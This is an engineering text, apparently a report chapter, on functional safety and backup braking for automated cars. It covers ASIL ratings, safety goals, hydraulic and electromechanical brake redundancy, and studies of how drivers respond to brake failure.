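Suppose a car's electric booster fails at 120 km/h, 250 m from stationary traffic. The hydraulic connection is intact, so the driver can still brake by leg force. In the previous section's illustrative car, a 500 N push without the booster gives a deceleration of about 3.2 m/s². If the driver takes one second to notice the hard pedal, then pushes with 500 N, the car stops after about 207 m. If the driver keeps to the usual 200 N, the car reaches the traffic at about 84 km/h.

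A crash at that speed can kill, so severity is 3. Drivers on busy motorways brake for slower traffic on nearly every trip, so exposure is 4. Controllability depends on what share of drivers would press the pedal hard enough in time. If the analysts estimate that 90% to 99% would, the rating is 2, the total is 9 and the grade is ASIL C.

Without a driver to press the pedal, the car reaches the queue at 120 km/h, so controllability becomes C3 and the grade becomes ASIL D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, this shift to C3 can generally be expected from automation level 3 upwards.

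Taking away the driver raises the rating from ASIL C to ASIL D only if the driver would still have had some means of controlling the car. Becker and colleagues rated a complete loss of braking as controllability 3 even with a driver at the wheel, so that failure was already ASIL D.

A vehicle with nobody aboard does not always get a controllability rating of 3. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) analysed a driverless truck that shields road workers on the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h. Because nobody was aboard, controllability depended on the people around the truck. They assigned no ASIL to a failure to detect an obstacle, because people can generally get out of the way of something that slow.

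### Which ratings are judgements

In that analysis, the severity and controllability ratings came only from the experts' judgment, but the group had investigated a few of the exposure figures, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder. This approach is probably typical of the field, but it is hard to know because manufacturers seldom publish their analyses.

Schrade relied less on opinion. He based his exposure ratings on driving data that Bosch collected from a fleet of cars, and he calculated severity from the speed at which a faulty car would leave the safe space around it. He still assumed, among other things, a two-second gap to the car in front and a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds. He set controllability to 3 throughout instead of estimating it.

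Gentle braking needs ASIL D and hard braking generally needs less, because drivers brake gently often and hard only occasionally. The most dependable braking path should therefore guarantee the first few m/s² of deceleration, and a less rigorously developed path can add the rest.

Schrade's simulations also show why a designer can't judge a failure by lost deceleration alone. With one front brake failed, a VW ID.3 could still brake at 6.6 m/s² in a straight line. But if the controller raised the force equally on the other three wheels, the car drifted more than 0.45 m sideways during mild braking at 50 km/h, even with the driver counter-steering. That could put the car among pedestrians, so the failure rated D. A controller that balanced the left and right forces where possible lowered the rating to A, with almost the same deceleration (6.2 m/s²).

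### What the goals say

Each hazard with an ASIL leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that specifies what must not happen. According to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), each goal has an ASIL, an intended safe state and a fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault may be present before it can cause a hazardous event. If one goal covers several hazards, it takes the highest ASIL among them. Becker and colleagues derived eight goals, including preventing unintended deceleration and preventing insufficient or lost braking, both rated ASIL D.

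Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer (2016) derived safety goals for the steering, brakes and drive of a car without human supervision in *Safety Goals and Functional Safety Requirements for Actuation Systems of Automated Vehicles*. They examined how each command in the control system could be unsafe if it was missing, given when not needed, badly timed, or lasted too long or too short a time. This produced 20 goals in ten pairs. One pair states that the controller "must engage brake when required" and must do so "only when required". Braking too late violates the first goal, and holding the brake too long violates the second. They assigned no ASILs, because those depend on where and how a particular vehicle drives.

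Their functional requirements then spell out what the system has to do to meet the goals:

- The brake controller and the brake must be fail-operational, with a continuous and sufficient power supply.
- The system must notice missing sensor readings and compensate for them, and readings and commands must arrive on time.
- Monitoring must cover mechanical wear as well as electronics, and must report any loss of ability to the controller above.
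- The brake and the drive motor must not work against each other at the same wheel.

The one exception is that a controller may be merely fail-safe if the designer can prove that other actuators will always make up for its loss. For example, one wheel's brake may switch itself off after a fault if the other three can always stop the car and keep it straight.

In a car with a driver, the requirements can be much lighter. Becker and colleagues list possible safe states for their hydraulic brake. For a serious electronic fault, the system disables all the electronic functions, lights a warning lamp and leaves the driver to brake with the mechanical brake.

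The driver's contribution is also easy to overlook because it is scattered through the design. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, reviewed the fault checks in Scania trucks' electronic brake system to see which relied on a person. The list had more than 700 entries. One check detected missing brake force when the driver pressed the pedal harder and harder. Without a driver, the automated system would have to compare the deceleration it requested with its own estimate of speed and position.

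Setting aside faults in other systems, less urgent faults, trailer and pedal checks, and repeats for each wheel left about 60 checks. Around 20 could run at start-up as they were. Each of the other 40 or so became a new requirement on the automated driving system. The exact numbers deserve some caution. Vehicle architects did the sorting because the brake specialist was unavailable, and they relied partly on which warning lamp a fault triggered.

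### Brake when asked, but never unasked

The two goals for the brakes, preventing unrequested braking and preventing loss of braking, conflict whenever the controller is unsure. Suppose that one of two channels reports a request for hard braking and the other reports none. If the controller switches off when in doubt, the car will not brake unasked, but it will also not brake if the request was real. This policy was acceptable when the electronics only assisted the driver's leg, because the driver could still brake without them. When the electronics are the only way to brake, switching them off leaves the car without brakes, which violates the second goal.

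To illustrate the trade-off between missed and unwanted braking, suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance per trip of failing to request braking when it is needed, the same chance of requesting it when it isn't, and that the channels fail independently.

| Rule for braking | Chance of missed braking | Chance of unrequested braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels asks | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
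| Both of two channels ask | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least two of three channels ask | About 1 in 33 million | About 1 in 33 million |

With two channels, the designer can only reduce one risk by increasing the other. A third channel makes both risks small at once, though two channels can make either risk alone slightly smaller. It needs more hardware, and it works only if no common cause makes two channels wrong at the same time. A good self-test also helps, since a channel that detects its own fault can shut down and leave the other in control.

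Unrequested braking is usually less dangerous than missing braking, but it is not a safe default. If a car travelling at 120 km/h suddenly brakes at 9 m/s² with another car one second behind, the two collide at a closing speed of about 45 km/h, even if the second car then brakes just as hard. This assumes that the second driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, which Schrade allows because the braking comes as a surprise and the brake lights may not come on. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s², the second driver has ample time to respond. This fits Schrade's finding that only very strong unrequested braking reaches ASIL D.

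Automatic emergency braking makes it harder to ensure that a car never brakes unasked. Without it, a designer could take a released pedal as a sign that the driver didn't want hard braking, and block any request for it. An emergency braking system has to brake hard when no foot is on the pedal, so the designer can't use that check. The computer must also be able to command nearly the full braking force, where a false request is most dangerous, and in a driverless car every request comes from a computer.

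One way to resolve this conflict is to limit what a single faulty part can do. For the steering of the Braunschweig group's road-works truck, Stolte and colleagues added a separate safety goal that capped the steering angle, so that a wrong command could push the truck into the next lane only slowly. The cap inherited ASIL D, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder fell from D to B. Similarly, a brake designer could let one channel command mild braking alone and require a second, independent confirmation for anything harder. Some manufacturers already count deceleration as "unintended" only above a threshold, and Becker and colleagues give 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²) as an example. However, the confirmation must arrive quickly, and losing it must not block a real emergency stop, or the same conflict will reappear in the confirmation step.

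### How far to trust the grades

Different analysts can give the same hazard different grades. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, argue that ratings vary between experts, and even for the same expert at different times, because the standard offers sample tables instead of a method for choosing the ratings. They also describe a steady tendency towards lower grades, which cost less to meet. Studies of brakes have found similar disagreement. Becker's analysts could not agree whether unintended acceleration caused by the brake system rated 2 or 3 for controllability. Schrade compared published grades for degraded braking and found that, at 2.44 m/s² and below, they ranged from A to D.

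To reduce variation between raters, Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for rating severity and controllability and tested them with international safety experts in a workshop. The rules helped, but they must be exhaustive or very well explained, because any gap leaves room for personal interpretation. A team following the same rule can also agree on a wrong rating. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues go further, proposing to tailor the analysis for automated driving around a numerical norm for risk.

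The dispute can hardly change the result for the basic goal of stopping a driverless car at road speed. Severity and controllability are both 3, and exposure is 4 because every trip involves braking, so the total is 10. The disagreements matter more for partial failures, hard braking and unrequested braking. In those cases, a designer should check whether the design would still be adequate if the goal were rated one grade higher.

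### Turning the goal into numbers

A usable braking requirement specifies how much deceleration remains after a fault, how soon it is available, how long it lasts and how straight the car stays. Without these details, a goal such as "prevent loss of braking" is too vague to build to or test.

The first two depend on each other. If a car travels at speed v, can see stopped traffic at distance d, and loses t seconds while it detects the fault and switches over, the deceleration it needs is

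a = v² / (2(d − vt)).

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) with a view of 200 m, a car that switches over in 0.3 seconds must decelerate at 2.9 m/s² to stop before the queue. If switching takes a full second, it must decelerate at 3.3 m/s². At the legal minimum of 2.44 m/s², the car would reach the queue at about 49 km/h even with the quicker switch. Schrade argues for 6.4 m/s² because of product liability. Existing brake systems can retain that much deceleration after a first fault, so a court might regard anything weaker as unreasonably dangerous. He assumes that switching off a failed channel takes 100 milliseconds, but says developers must still verify this value.

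For an illustrative driverless car with a top speed of 120 km/h, the requirement after any single brake fault might read:

| Quantity | Example requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining deceleration | At least 3 m/s² on a level road, plus 1 m/s² on a 10% descent | Stops within a 200 m view |
| Time to switch over | At most 0.3 s from the fault to effective backup braking | Costs 10 m at top speed |
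| Time the backup lasts | At least 60 s of braking, then a mechanical lock | A gentle stop at 1 m/s² takes 33 s |
| Stability | Less than 0.45 m of sideways drift, with steering retained | Keeps the car away from people and traffic beside it |
| Unrequested braking | No more than 2 m/s² from any single fault | Gives following drivers time to react |

The 60-second period would have to be longer if the car is meant to drive on to a lay-by before stopping. The designer also has to state the road grip on which the figures are based, because no backup can deliver 3 m/s² on ice.

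## Backup through a hydraulic link to the pedal

A car with electronic brakes can keep a hydraulic link between the pedal and the wheels, so that the driver can still brake by foot if the brake motor stops. All About Industries' *Bosch tests brake-by-wire system on public roads and in various climate zones* notes that today's brake systems still get their redundancy from a mechanical connection to the pedal. Suppliers use two main layouts. A two-unit ("two-box") brake has an electric booster and a separate stability-control unit between the master cylinder and the wheels. A one-unit ("one-box") brake combines them in a single housing, with valves that reconnect the pedal to the wheels if the power fails.

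The one-unit layout descends from Mercedes's Sensotronic Brake Control of the early 2000s. Automotive Tech Info's *Sensotronic Service* (2020) lists a pedal sensor, a tandem master cylinder and a pressure simulator, mounted where the vacuum booster would normally be. If the system's pump and accumulator failed, the driver could still apply the front brakes by foot. Toyota's electronically controlled brake also relied on the driver's leg for backup. After Mercedes recalled its system, Bosch kept a direct link between the pedal and the master cylinder in its electric booster, the iBooster.

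### Two units that can each build pressure

When the driver presses the pedal, a rod moves towards the master cylinder and a sensor measures its travel. The booster's motor then also pushes on the master cylinder through a gear. The fluid flows through the open valves of the stability-control unit to the calipers.

According to Bosch's data sheet *iBooster*, the motor alone can supply up to 6.2 kN. That force would produce 155 bar in the 4 cm² master cylinder of the earlier example car and, with enough tyre grip, slow the car at about 10 m/s².

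If the booster fails, the rod still pushes the master-cylinder piston, and the stability-control unit can use its pump to add to the driver's effort. The unit measures the pressure the driver's foot has produced, closes the path back to the master cylinder and pumps more fluid to the wheel brakes. This function is often called hydraulic boost compensation.

| Fault | What takes over | Deceleration in the illustrative car | Pedal |
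|---|---|---|---|
| Booster loses power or its controller fails | Foot, helped by the stability-control pump | Can be close to normal for a few seconds | Short and hard |
| Whole car loses power | Foot alone on four wheels, without anti-lock | 1.3 m/s² at 200 N, 3.2 m/s² at 500 N | Short and hard |
| Stability-control unit fails | Booster continues | Normal, but without anti-lock control of each wheel | Normal |
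| One circuit leaks | The other circuit, still boosted | 3.2 m/s² at 200 N, instead of 6.4 | Long and spongy |
| Pedal-travel sensor fails | A second sensor, or the pump guided by master-cylinder pressure | Normal, or as for a failed booster | Normal, or short and hard |

The pump is slower than the booster. According to Bosch's *Powertrain and Electrified Mobility* (2019), the iBooster builds pressure three times as fast as a normal stability-control unit. If the booster reaches full pressure in 0.15 seconds and the pump in 0.45, the pump adds about 4 m to a stop from 100 km/h. The pump's limited endurance matters more, because it can boost the brakes or hold pressure for only a few seconds at a time. That may be enough for a hard stop from 100 km/h, but not for a long descent, and it is far less than the 60 seconds in the example requirement for a driverless car.

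Neither unit works without electricity. Bosch gives the iBooster's main operating range as 9.8 to 16 volts, so a weak 12-volt battery could fall below that range well before it is flat.

Drivers can learn something about a brake fault from the change in pedal feel. Retzer, Stephenson and colleagues (2015) reproduced three conditions in a stationary BMW for *Brake tests to evaluate the human behaviour at different brake pedal characteristics*. A force of 300 N moved the pedal about 65 mm with normal brakes, 35 mm with a failed booster and 120 mm with a failed circuit. They modelled a conventional brake, but a car with an electric booster should feel similar because its pedal pushes on the same kind of master cylinder.

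### One unit with a disconnected pedal

BMW introduced a one-unit brake in the X5 in 2018, using Continental's MK C1. BMW's *DSCi* (2018) calls separating the driver from the wheel hydraulics the system's technical highlight.

In normal driving, the pedal pushes fluid from a small master cylinder into the simulator, where an elastic element pushes back. Closed isolation valves keep this fluid away from the wheels. An electric motor drives a separate piston that sends fluid to the calipers. The motor and the foot therefore press on different fluid, and Audi says the driver doesn't feel the usual pulsing through the pedal when the anti-lock system operates.

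When the current stops, springs move each valve to its default position. The isolation valves open, the valve to the simulator closes so that the driver doesn't waste fluid and effort there, and other valves shut off the electric piston. Pressing the pedal then pushes fluid directly to the wheel brakes. Continental's *The Future of Brakes* describes this fallback in the first production MK C1, where two valves switch automatically after a complete electrical failure and the driver's foot generates the pressure.

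| Fault | What takes over | Deceleration in the illustrative car | Pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails, or the whole controller | Foot alone, without anti-lock | 1.3 m/s² at 200 N, 3.2 m/s² at 500 N | Short and hard |
| One wheel circuit leaks | Electric piston, with the leaking circuit shut off | About half of normal | Normal, because the simulator still works |
| Pedal's own circuit leaks | Electric piston, if the sensors still give a usable request | Normal, until the power fails | Longer travel, or sinking |
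| Pedal-travel sensor fails | Pressure sensor in the pedal circuit | Normal, or as for a power failure | Normal, or short and hard |

In a one-unit brake, the master cylinder doesn't supply the wheels in normal driving, so the designer can make it narrower to strengthen braking by foot alone. If its area is 3 cm² instead of 4, a 500 N push produces 67 bar instead of 50, and the illustrative car slows at 4.3 m/s² instead of 3.2. However, the pedal must travel a third farther to move the same amount of fluid. This limits how narrow the cylinder can be, because the pedal must still close the gap between pads and disc and build pressure before it reaches the floor.

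A controller failure is more serious here than in the two-unit layout, because the same housing contains the booster, anti-lock braking and stability control. In one recall, Audi warned that a failed part could disable all three at once, although full mechanical braking would remain. Continental's newer MK C2 has two circuit boards and two processors, so more functions can survive an electronic fault, but this does not help if the car's only motor-driven piston jams.

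Automotive Tech Info's *Introduction to BMW DSCi Dynamic Stability Control Integrated* (2020) explains that BMW's software monitors the fluid-level sensor for signs of a leak. The system can then deactivate one circuit and brake with the other. BMW splits the circuits diagonally, so one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel keep working. Because the driver is still pressing on the simulator, the pedal may feel normal while half the brakes are off, so the warning lamp matters more than it does in a conventional car.

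A failed pedal sensor is easier to handle because the unit can measure the driver's request in two ways. The one-unit brake described in BWI Group's *Optimising brake pedal feel through software* has one sensor for travel and another for pressure. The simulator links the two quantities, so a given travel should always produce roughly the same pressure. If the readings disagree, the controller can detect a fault but can't tell which sensor is wrong. A third reading, such as one from a second sensing element in the travel sensor, can identify the faulty sensor. Without a third reading, the safest response may be to open the isolation valves and let the driver's foot supply the braking pressure.

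An isolation valve that sticks shut could go unnoticed in everyday driving, so UNECE's rule on idle backups makes a regular self-test important. BMW's unit runs a pre-drive check.

Tesla's recent Model Y has a similar test. Tessie's *DPB_a224_brakeBoostLost*, a third-party copy of one of the car's alerts, lists "a latent fault that might jeopardize the hydraulic backup functionality" among the possible causes. The car can first detect this fault just after a new operating cycle begins, if nobody has braked yet. It then switches to unboosted hydraulic braking, requests boost compensation when the driver presses the pedal, and warns that braking may require more effort.

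The abbreviation DPB in the alert matches Bosch's "decoupled power brake", which Bosch Engineering's *Braking systems* lists as a two-unit design with a separate stability-control unit. A two-unit car may therefore also have a disconnected pedal. An engineer needs a car's valve diagram, not just the number of units, to predict how it will behave after a fault.

### Whether drivers press hard enough

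The figures for unboosted braking apply only if the driver keeps pushing when the pedal feels wrong. In *Drivers' Perception of and Response to Brake Failure*, Jamson and Smith tested whether drivers do this, using 48 drivers in a Ford Mondeo on a closed road. A traffic light turned red as the car approached at 40 mph (64 km/h), leaving 58 m to stop. Each driver first stopped with normal brakes, then once with a failed booster and once with a failed circuit. The failed booster raised the effort needed for a given deceleration about tenfold, and the failed circuit halved the available deceleration.

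Drivers given no information about brake faults crossed the stop line nearly 7 m/s (25 km/h) faster than in their normal stops. For those who had studied the handbook the day before, the increase was about 4.5 m/s, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The standard warning lamp was ineffective overall. Drivers did worse with the failed booster than with the failed circuit.

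The test was demanding because a driver who needed one second to react would have had to brake at 4 m/s² to stop at the line, well above the legal minimum after a failure. But many drivers also did not use all the braking they had left. The University of Leeds' *Drivers Perception of Secondary Braking Systems* reports that about half of maximum braking typically remains after a partial failure, and that most drivers in the project could not use all of it. Many drivers mistake the hard or spongy pedal for a total failure.

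The driver's strength also limits the backup. Retzer and colleagues cite a finding that only about 2.5% of women drivers can push harder than 500 N, the maximum force UNECE allows in the secondary-braking test. A backup that needs the full 500 N to pass is therefore of little use to many drivers. The backup also differs more from normal braking in a car with a one-unit brake system. Continental promotes the MK C1 partly on the grounds that full braking no longer depends on how hard the driver presses the pedal, so an owner may have driven for years without ever pressing a brake pedal hard.

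In Jamson and Smith's follow-up study in a driving simulator, drivers lost significantly less of their normal stopping performance when a 400 N push gave 3.2 m/s² than when they needed 500 N for 2.9 m/s². The narrower master cylinder in the illustrative car would meet the better of these standards, with 3.4 m/s² at 400 N. A combined light and alarm 30 seconds before the failure also helped, but a warning that came on only as the driver braked made no significant difference. An early warning is possible for a slow leak or a weakening battery, but not for a motor that fails suddenly.

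### The same backup with an empty seat

Despite these weaknesses, the hydraulic link suits driver assistance up to level 2, because the driver is already supervising. At level 3, a driver might need ten seconds to take over, and at 100 km/h the car would travel 278 m in that time. Bosch therefore treats brake redundancy as a requirement from level 3 upwards.

If the power fails in an empty car while the computer is braking, the valves of a one-unit brake can release the brakes. The master cylinder is open to the fluid reservoir when the pedal is at rest, so when the power loss opens the isolation valves, the pressure in the calipers escapes towards the reservoir. If a driver is pressing the pedal, opening these valves restores braking.

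An automated car therefore needs a second powered source of pressure, which the two-unit layout already contains. 42how's *Intelligent Chassis Technology (16)* (2023) describes how engineers adapt this layout by giving the booster and the stability-control unit independent power supplies and controllers. The backup must slow the car, keep it stable and prevent the front wheels from locking, because locked wheels cannot steer.

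Bosch says that either of its two units can prevent wheel lock-up by varying the brake pressure. The stability-control unit does this better because it has valves for each wheel, whereas the booster acts on the master cylinder and changes the pressure at all the wheels together. On a road with dry asphalt under the left wheels and ice under the right, separate control might decelerate the car at nearly 5 m/s². The booster might decelerate it at only 2 m/s² if it has to keep the wheels on the ice from locking.

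A brake system built as a single unit needs extra hardware for backup. Continental (2017) described a version of its MK C1 for highly automated driving that adds a hydraulic brake extension, derived from the company's MK 100 stability-control unit. In normal operation, pressure from the MK C1 passes through the extension, which frequently tests itself. If the MK C1 fails completely, the extension brakes the front wheels with its own pump and keeps them from locking.

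In the illustrative car on a dry road, the front brakes alone can provide a deceleration of up to 5.6 m/s², well above the 3 m/s² in the example requirement. On packed snow with a grip of 0.3, they would provide only about 1.9 m/s², compared with 2.9 m/s² for all four wheels. Continental was developing a cooperative mode for when the MK C1's electric piston fails but its valves still work. In this mode, the extension sends some of its pressure back through those valves to the rear brakes.

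| Supplier | Two-unit layout | One-unit layout | Unit added to the one-unit layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | iBooster or decoupled power brake, with ESP stability control | Integrated power brake | Redundant brake unit |
| Continental, now Aumovio | | MK C1, MK C2 | MK 100 hydraulic brake extension |
| ZF | Electronic brake booster with EBC470 stability control | Integrated Brake Control | Secondary Brake Module |

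Current products follow the same pattern. Aumovio's *MK C2 HAD redundant one-box system* offers the MK C2 with the hydraulic extension for level 3 and above, including robotaxis. In Bosch's *Act*, the redundant brake unit supplements the integrated power brake in automated vehicles. ZF presents its Secondary Brake Module as a fallback for automation up to level 4 or 5, though its *Integrated Brake Control (IBC)* mentions redundant options only up to level 4. ZF supplied the two-unit combination for Volkswagen's ID.3 and ID.4, which have drivers (ZF, 2021).

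All three suppliers advertise a response time of about 150 milliseconds for their one-unit brakes, but this figure applies when the main unit is working. Aumovio's and ZF's product pages don't give the deceleration that the added unit can provide alone, so a carmaker has to get that figure from the supplier and check it in the vehicle.

The added unit provides a second source of pressure, but both units still push fluid through the same pipes to the same calipers. If a front hose bursts, neither can brake that wheel. The fluid supply must also be arranged so that one leak cannot drain both units.

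A car does not need a hydraulic link to the pedal if it has two powered units that can each stop it. Continental offers the MK C2 with an electronic pedal and no hydraulic fallback, and says such a system must be redundant. Bosch's *Brake-by-wire* describes a similar design with two independent hydraulic actuators. According to Autocar's *Why there's no stopping the rise of brake-by-wire technology*, Bosch expects 5.5 million vehicles worldwide to have brake-by-wire by 2030.

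### What the parking brake can add

An electric parking brake can still slow the car when hydraulic pressure is gone, because its motors clamp the rear pads directly. The motors cannot adjust the clamping force as quickly as anti-lock valves, so a controller should keep deceleration well below 2.7 m/s², the level at which the example car's rear wheels lock on a dry road, and lower still on a wet bend.

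A parking brake switch that operates the service brake is useful if something fails between the driver's foot and the master cylinder, because pressing the pedal then no longer applies the brakes. Audi (2024) told owners in one recall that if a screw connection at the brake booster separated completely, only the emergency braking function could stop the car.

Whether the parking brake still works after a fault depends on what controls and powers it. If its motors are controlled only by the one-unit brake, they can't be operated when that unit fails. Continental uses the two processors of the MK C2 to control the parking brake redundantly, and ZF's two-unit system for Volkswagen can control the parking hold from either the booster or the stability-control unit. Both companies say this lets the carmaker leave out the mechanical lock in the drivetrain. That saves weight and cost but removes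 a separate way of holding the parked car.

A driverless car needs the parking brake at the end of every emergency stop, because hydraulic pressure may escape once the power runs out. The controller must apply the mechanical lock while it still has enough energy to run the motors. The lock must also be strong enough to hold the vehicle. ZF's *Braking Evolution* (2025) says an electric parking brake cannot clamp the rear brakes hard enough to park heavy pick-ups, and offers an electromechanical brake instead.

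### What regenerative braking can add

The Audi e-tron's drive motors can slow the car at about 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s², depending on the battery's charge and the driving situation, according to the enthusiast site Electric Has Gone Audi. This is more than the 2.44 m/s² UNECE requires after a failure, and over 90% of ordinary braking is gentler than 0.3 g. At a steady 0.3 g, a car would slow from 100 to 10 km/h in about 130 m and lose 99% of its kinetic energy.

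The battery's charging limit can cut this figure sharply. For a 2,500 kg car, braking at 0.3 g from 100 km/h initially produces about 204 kW. If a cold or nearly full battery can accept only 50 kW, the initial deceleration drops to about 0.7 m/s², ignoring losses. Under a power limit, regenerative braking is therefore weakest at high speed, when the driver needs it most.

Regenerative braking also fades near the end of a stop. An Audi training document published by NHTSA states that the e-tron's regenerative capacity falls as the speed drops, and that the car cannot stop without its service brakes. The parking brake could finish the stop if the hydraulics failed, but a designer would have to coordinate it with regenerative braking and test the handover between them.

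The same document shows that regenerative braking depends on the anti-lock controller. When the driver presses the brake pedal, the anti-lock controller signals the motor controller over a data network, and the motor controller commands the regenerative braking. If the anti-lock controller fails, the motors and battery may still work, but they receive no request to slow the car. To count regeneration as a backup for that failure, the designer must give the motor controller another way to receive the braking request, either from the pedal or from the automated driving system.

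## Backup without a hydraulic or mechanical link

A car with four electromechanical brakes (EMBs) has no hydraulic link between the pedal and the brakes, so every backup must be a second electrical path from the braking request to the wheels. The designer has to duplicate the pedal sensors, controllers, data networks and power supplies, and arrange the four wheel brakes so that if some fail, the rest still provide enough braking.

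### How the caliper clamps, holds and releases

When a braking request arrives, power electronics feed current to the motor at the wheel, which presses the pads onto the disc through a gear and a screw. For a clamping force F, a screw that advances p metres per turn, a gear ratio i and an efficiency η, the motor needs a torque of

T = Fp / (2πηi).

A motor driving a screw with a 4 mm lead through a 20:1 gear at 70% efficiency needs only about 1.1 newton-metres of torque to clamp with 25,000 newtons, as in the earlier example car. If the pads have to move 0.8 mm to close the gap and squeeze the caliper, the motor makes four turns.

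The motor must keep drawing current to hold the clamping force, and this current heats the motor. To release the brake, the motor turns backwards and pulls the pads clear of the disc. Schrade assumes that the controller estimates the clamping force from the motor's current and the rotor's position, and checks the estimate against the wheel's speed. The brake works less well if one of these three measurements is lost, and stops working if two are lost.

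If the power fails during braking, whether the brake releases depends largely on friction in the screw and gears. The squeezed caliper springs back and releases the brake if friction is low, but if friction is high, the pads stay clamped and one dragging wheel can pull the car off course. *Functional Safety (ASIL-D) for an Electro Mechanical Brake* notes that a brake can be required to release when the power is off, and must not stick. A parked car needs its brake to stay on, so an EMB that also serves as the parking brake needs a separate latch that holds without current. The latch must not engage by mistake on the road.

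Schrade sets a much looser limit for a caliper that stops working than for one that brakes out of control. He allows the first failure up to once in 10,000 hours, because three other brakes remain, but the second less than once in 100 million hours, because a single caliper braking out of control can endanger the car. The first limit reflects only safety, and buyers would expect far better, since at that rate each caliper would have about a 40% chance of failing over a working life of 5,000 hours.

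In Schrade's calculations, adding a second motor to the caliper hardly improves availability if both motors drive a shared gear. Two complete sets of motor and gear improve it greatly, but they roughly double the chance that a gear jams with the brake on. A cheaper option is a spring that a solenoid releases after a failure. The spring presses the pad with a fixed force, which must be low enough not to lock the wheel.

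Space is also tight. One front caliper designed in 2025 for a 2,800 kg electric SUV has two 48-volt motors, each moving its own side of the pad carrier through a lever, so that one can work if the other stops. The motors, developed for mobile robots, are each nearly 10 cm across and together add 1.7 kg at each wheel. The engineers aimed for a deceleration of 0.7 g, but they had only calculated the caliper's performance and had not yet built a prototype.

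### Reading the pedal

As in a one-unit hydraulic brake, a third reading can resolve a disagreement between two pedal sensors. The controller can take the middle value, so one bad sensor cannot push the result outside the range of the two good ones. If the sensors read 40%, 41% and 90% of full travel, the controller uses 41% and ignores the third sensor from then on. Only two sensors then remain, and if they disagree, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

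Schrade's failure-rate calculations support this reasoning. Pedals with two sensors and no other check reached only ordinary quality management. Pedals with three sensors met the ASIL D hardware target if the two controllers shared their readings, and pedals with four sensors also met it.

When three sensors share two power supplies, one supply has to feed two of them. If that supply fails, only one sensor still works, and there is no second reading to check it against. The designer can avoid this by feeding every sensor from both supplies, or by fitting four sensors in two pairs, each with its own supply. If the two readings in a pair disagree, the car stops using that pair and relies on the other.

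When two brake pedal sensors disagree, the accelerator can help show which one is right. Schrade's controller uses the lower braking request if the driver is pressing the accelerator, and the higher one otherwise. If the driver is pressing neither pedal, a faulty sensor could therefore brake the car, so Schrade suggests briefly limiting the braking to see whether the driver responds by pressing the accelerator. Software can also help settle the disagreement by using cameras and radar to estimate whether the driver means to brake. But with one pedal sensor per controller and no link between the controllers, the software would have to misjudge the situation no more than once in 100 million hours.

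### Controllers that check themselves

A controller that sends wrong commands is more dangerous than one that sends none. Designers therefore use self-checking pairs, in which two processors run the same calculation and compare the results. If the results differ, the pair stops transmitting and a second pair takes over, so the design needs four processors. Three processors with a majority vote can also survive one fault, but whatever compares their outputs must not become a weak point itself.

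Schrade finds that three processing channels are generally enough. They can share one housing, although water or heat could then disable all three. Alternatively, they can be split between two controllers, one with two channels and the other with a single channel that has very thorough self-tests.

Electronics in the wheel units can do part of the checking. Schrade distinguishes "simple" actuators, which contain only a motor and gears, from "semi-smart" and "smart" ones, which have their own electronics. If the pedal also has a direct data link to the electronics at the front wheels, those electronics can compare the pedal signal with the central command. A centralised layout then needs only one well-tested central channel. In Schrade's relative cost model, this makes central control about 30% cheaper than in the cheapest design for simple actuators, but the wheel units cost more.

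### Which wheels should fail together

If each power supply feeds two wheels, the designer has to choose between a diagonal split and a front/rear split. Schrade simulated both splits on a VW ID.3, a Tesla Model S, a Mercedes EQS and a VW ID.4. The figures below are for a dry road with very good grip and a controller that balances left and right forces where it can, while leaving a margin before the tyres slip.

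| What fails | Deceleration left, four cars |
|---|---|
| One front brake | 6.1–6.4 m/s² |
| One rear brake | 7.2–7.4 m/s² |
| One diagonal pair | 4.5 m/s² |
| Both front brakes | 3.8–4.1 m/s² |
| Both rear brakes | 5.0–5.5 m/s² |

All of these decelerations exceed the legal minimum of 2.44 m/s², but only the loss of a single brake leaves roughly the 6.4 m/s² that Schrade recommends for product liability.

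The diagonal split reduces stability somewhat. If the remaining front and rear wheels brake equally, their turning effects cancel and the car stays straight. But the rear wheel carries less load, so it reaches its limit first, at a deceleration of 2.7 m/s² in the illustrative car from the earlier sections. Braking the front wheel harder can raise the deceleration to the 3.9 m/s² calculated there, but the car then pulls towards that wheel's side, and the driver or the steering controller has to correct it.

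A front/rear split keeps the left and right forces balanced, but the outcome depends strongly on which supply fails. If only the front brakes work, the rear tyres can still keep the car straight, but braking with only the rear wheels risks a spin. On packed snow with a grip of 0.3, the illustrative car would decelerate at 1.9 m/s² with its front brakes, 1.5 with a diagonal pair and 1.1 with its rear brakes. A diagonal split therefore gives more deceleration in the worst case, provided the controller can manage the pull to one side.

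A parking brake could close some of the gap. Schrade calculates that a parking brake able to hold a car on a 20% slope could slow it at 1.9 m/s², which would raise total deceleration from 4.5 to 6.4 m/s². This works only if the parking brake motors act on the failed wheels and get power from the surviving supply. Most cars have these motors on only one axle, so after a diagonal failure only one of the two failed wheels would have a motor.

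### One fault at a time

*A Study on TSC (Technical Safety Concept) Design and Verification in EMB* (2026) describes a main central controller, a backup central controller and four wheel controllers, which communicate over CAN FD, a fast version of the usual vehicle network. A reference design can combine these with four pedal sensors, two power supplies and two separate networks that both reach every wheel. Supply A feeds the main controller, one pair of pedal sensors, and the left front and right rear brakes. Supply B feeds the backup controller, the other pair of pedal sensors and the other two brakes.

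| First fault | How the car detects it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One pedal sensor reads too high | It disagrees with its partner, while the other pair agrees | Full braking |
| Main controller miscalculates | Its two processors disagree, and it stops transmitting | Full braking through the backup controller |
| One network fails | Valid messages stop arriving on it | Full braking through the other network |
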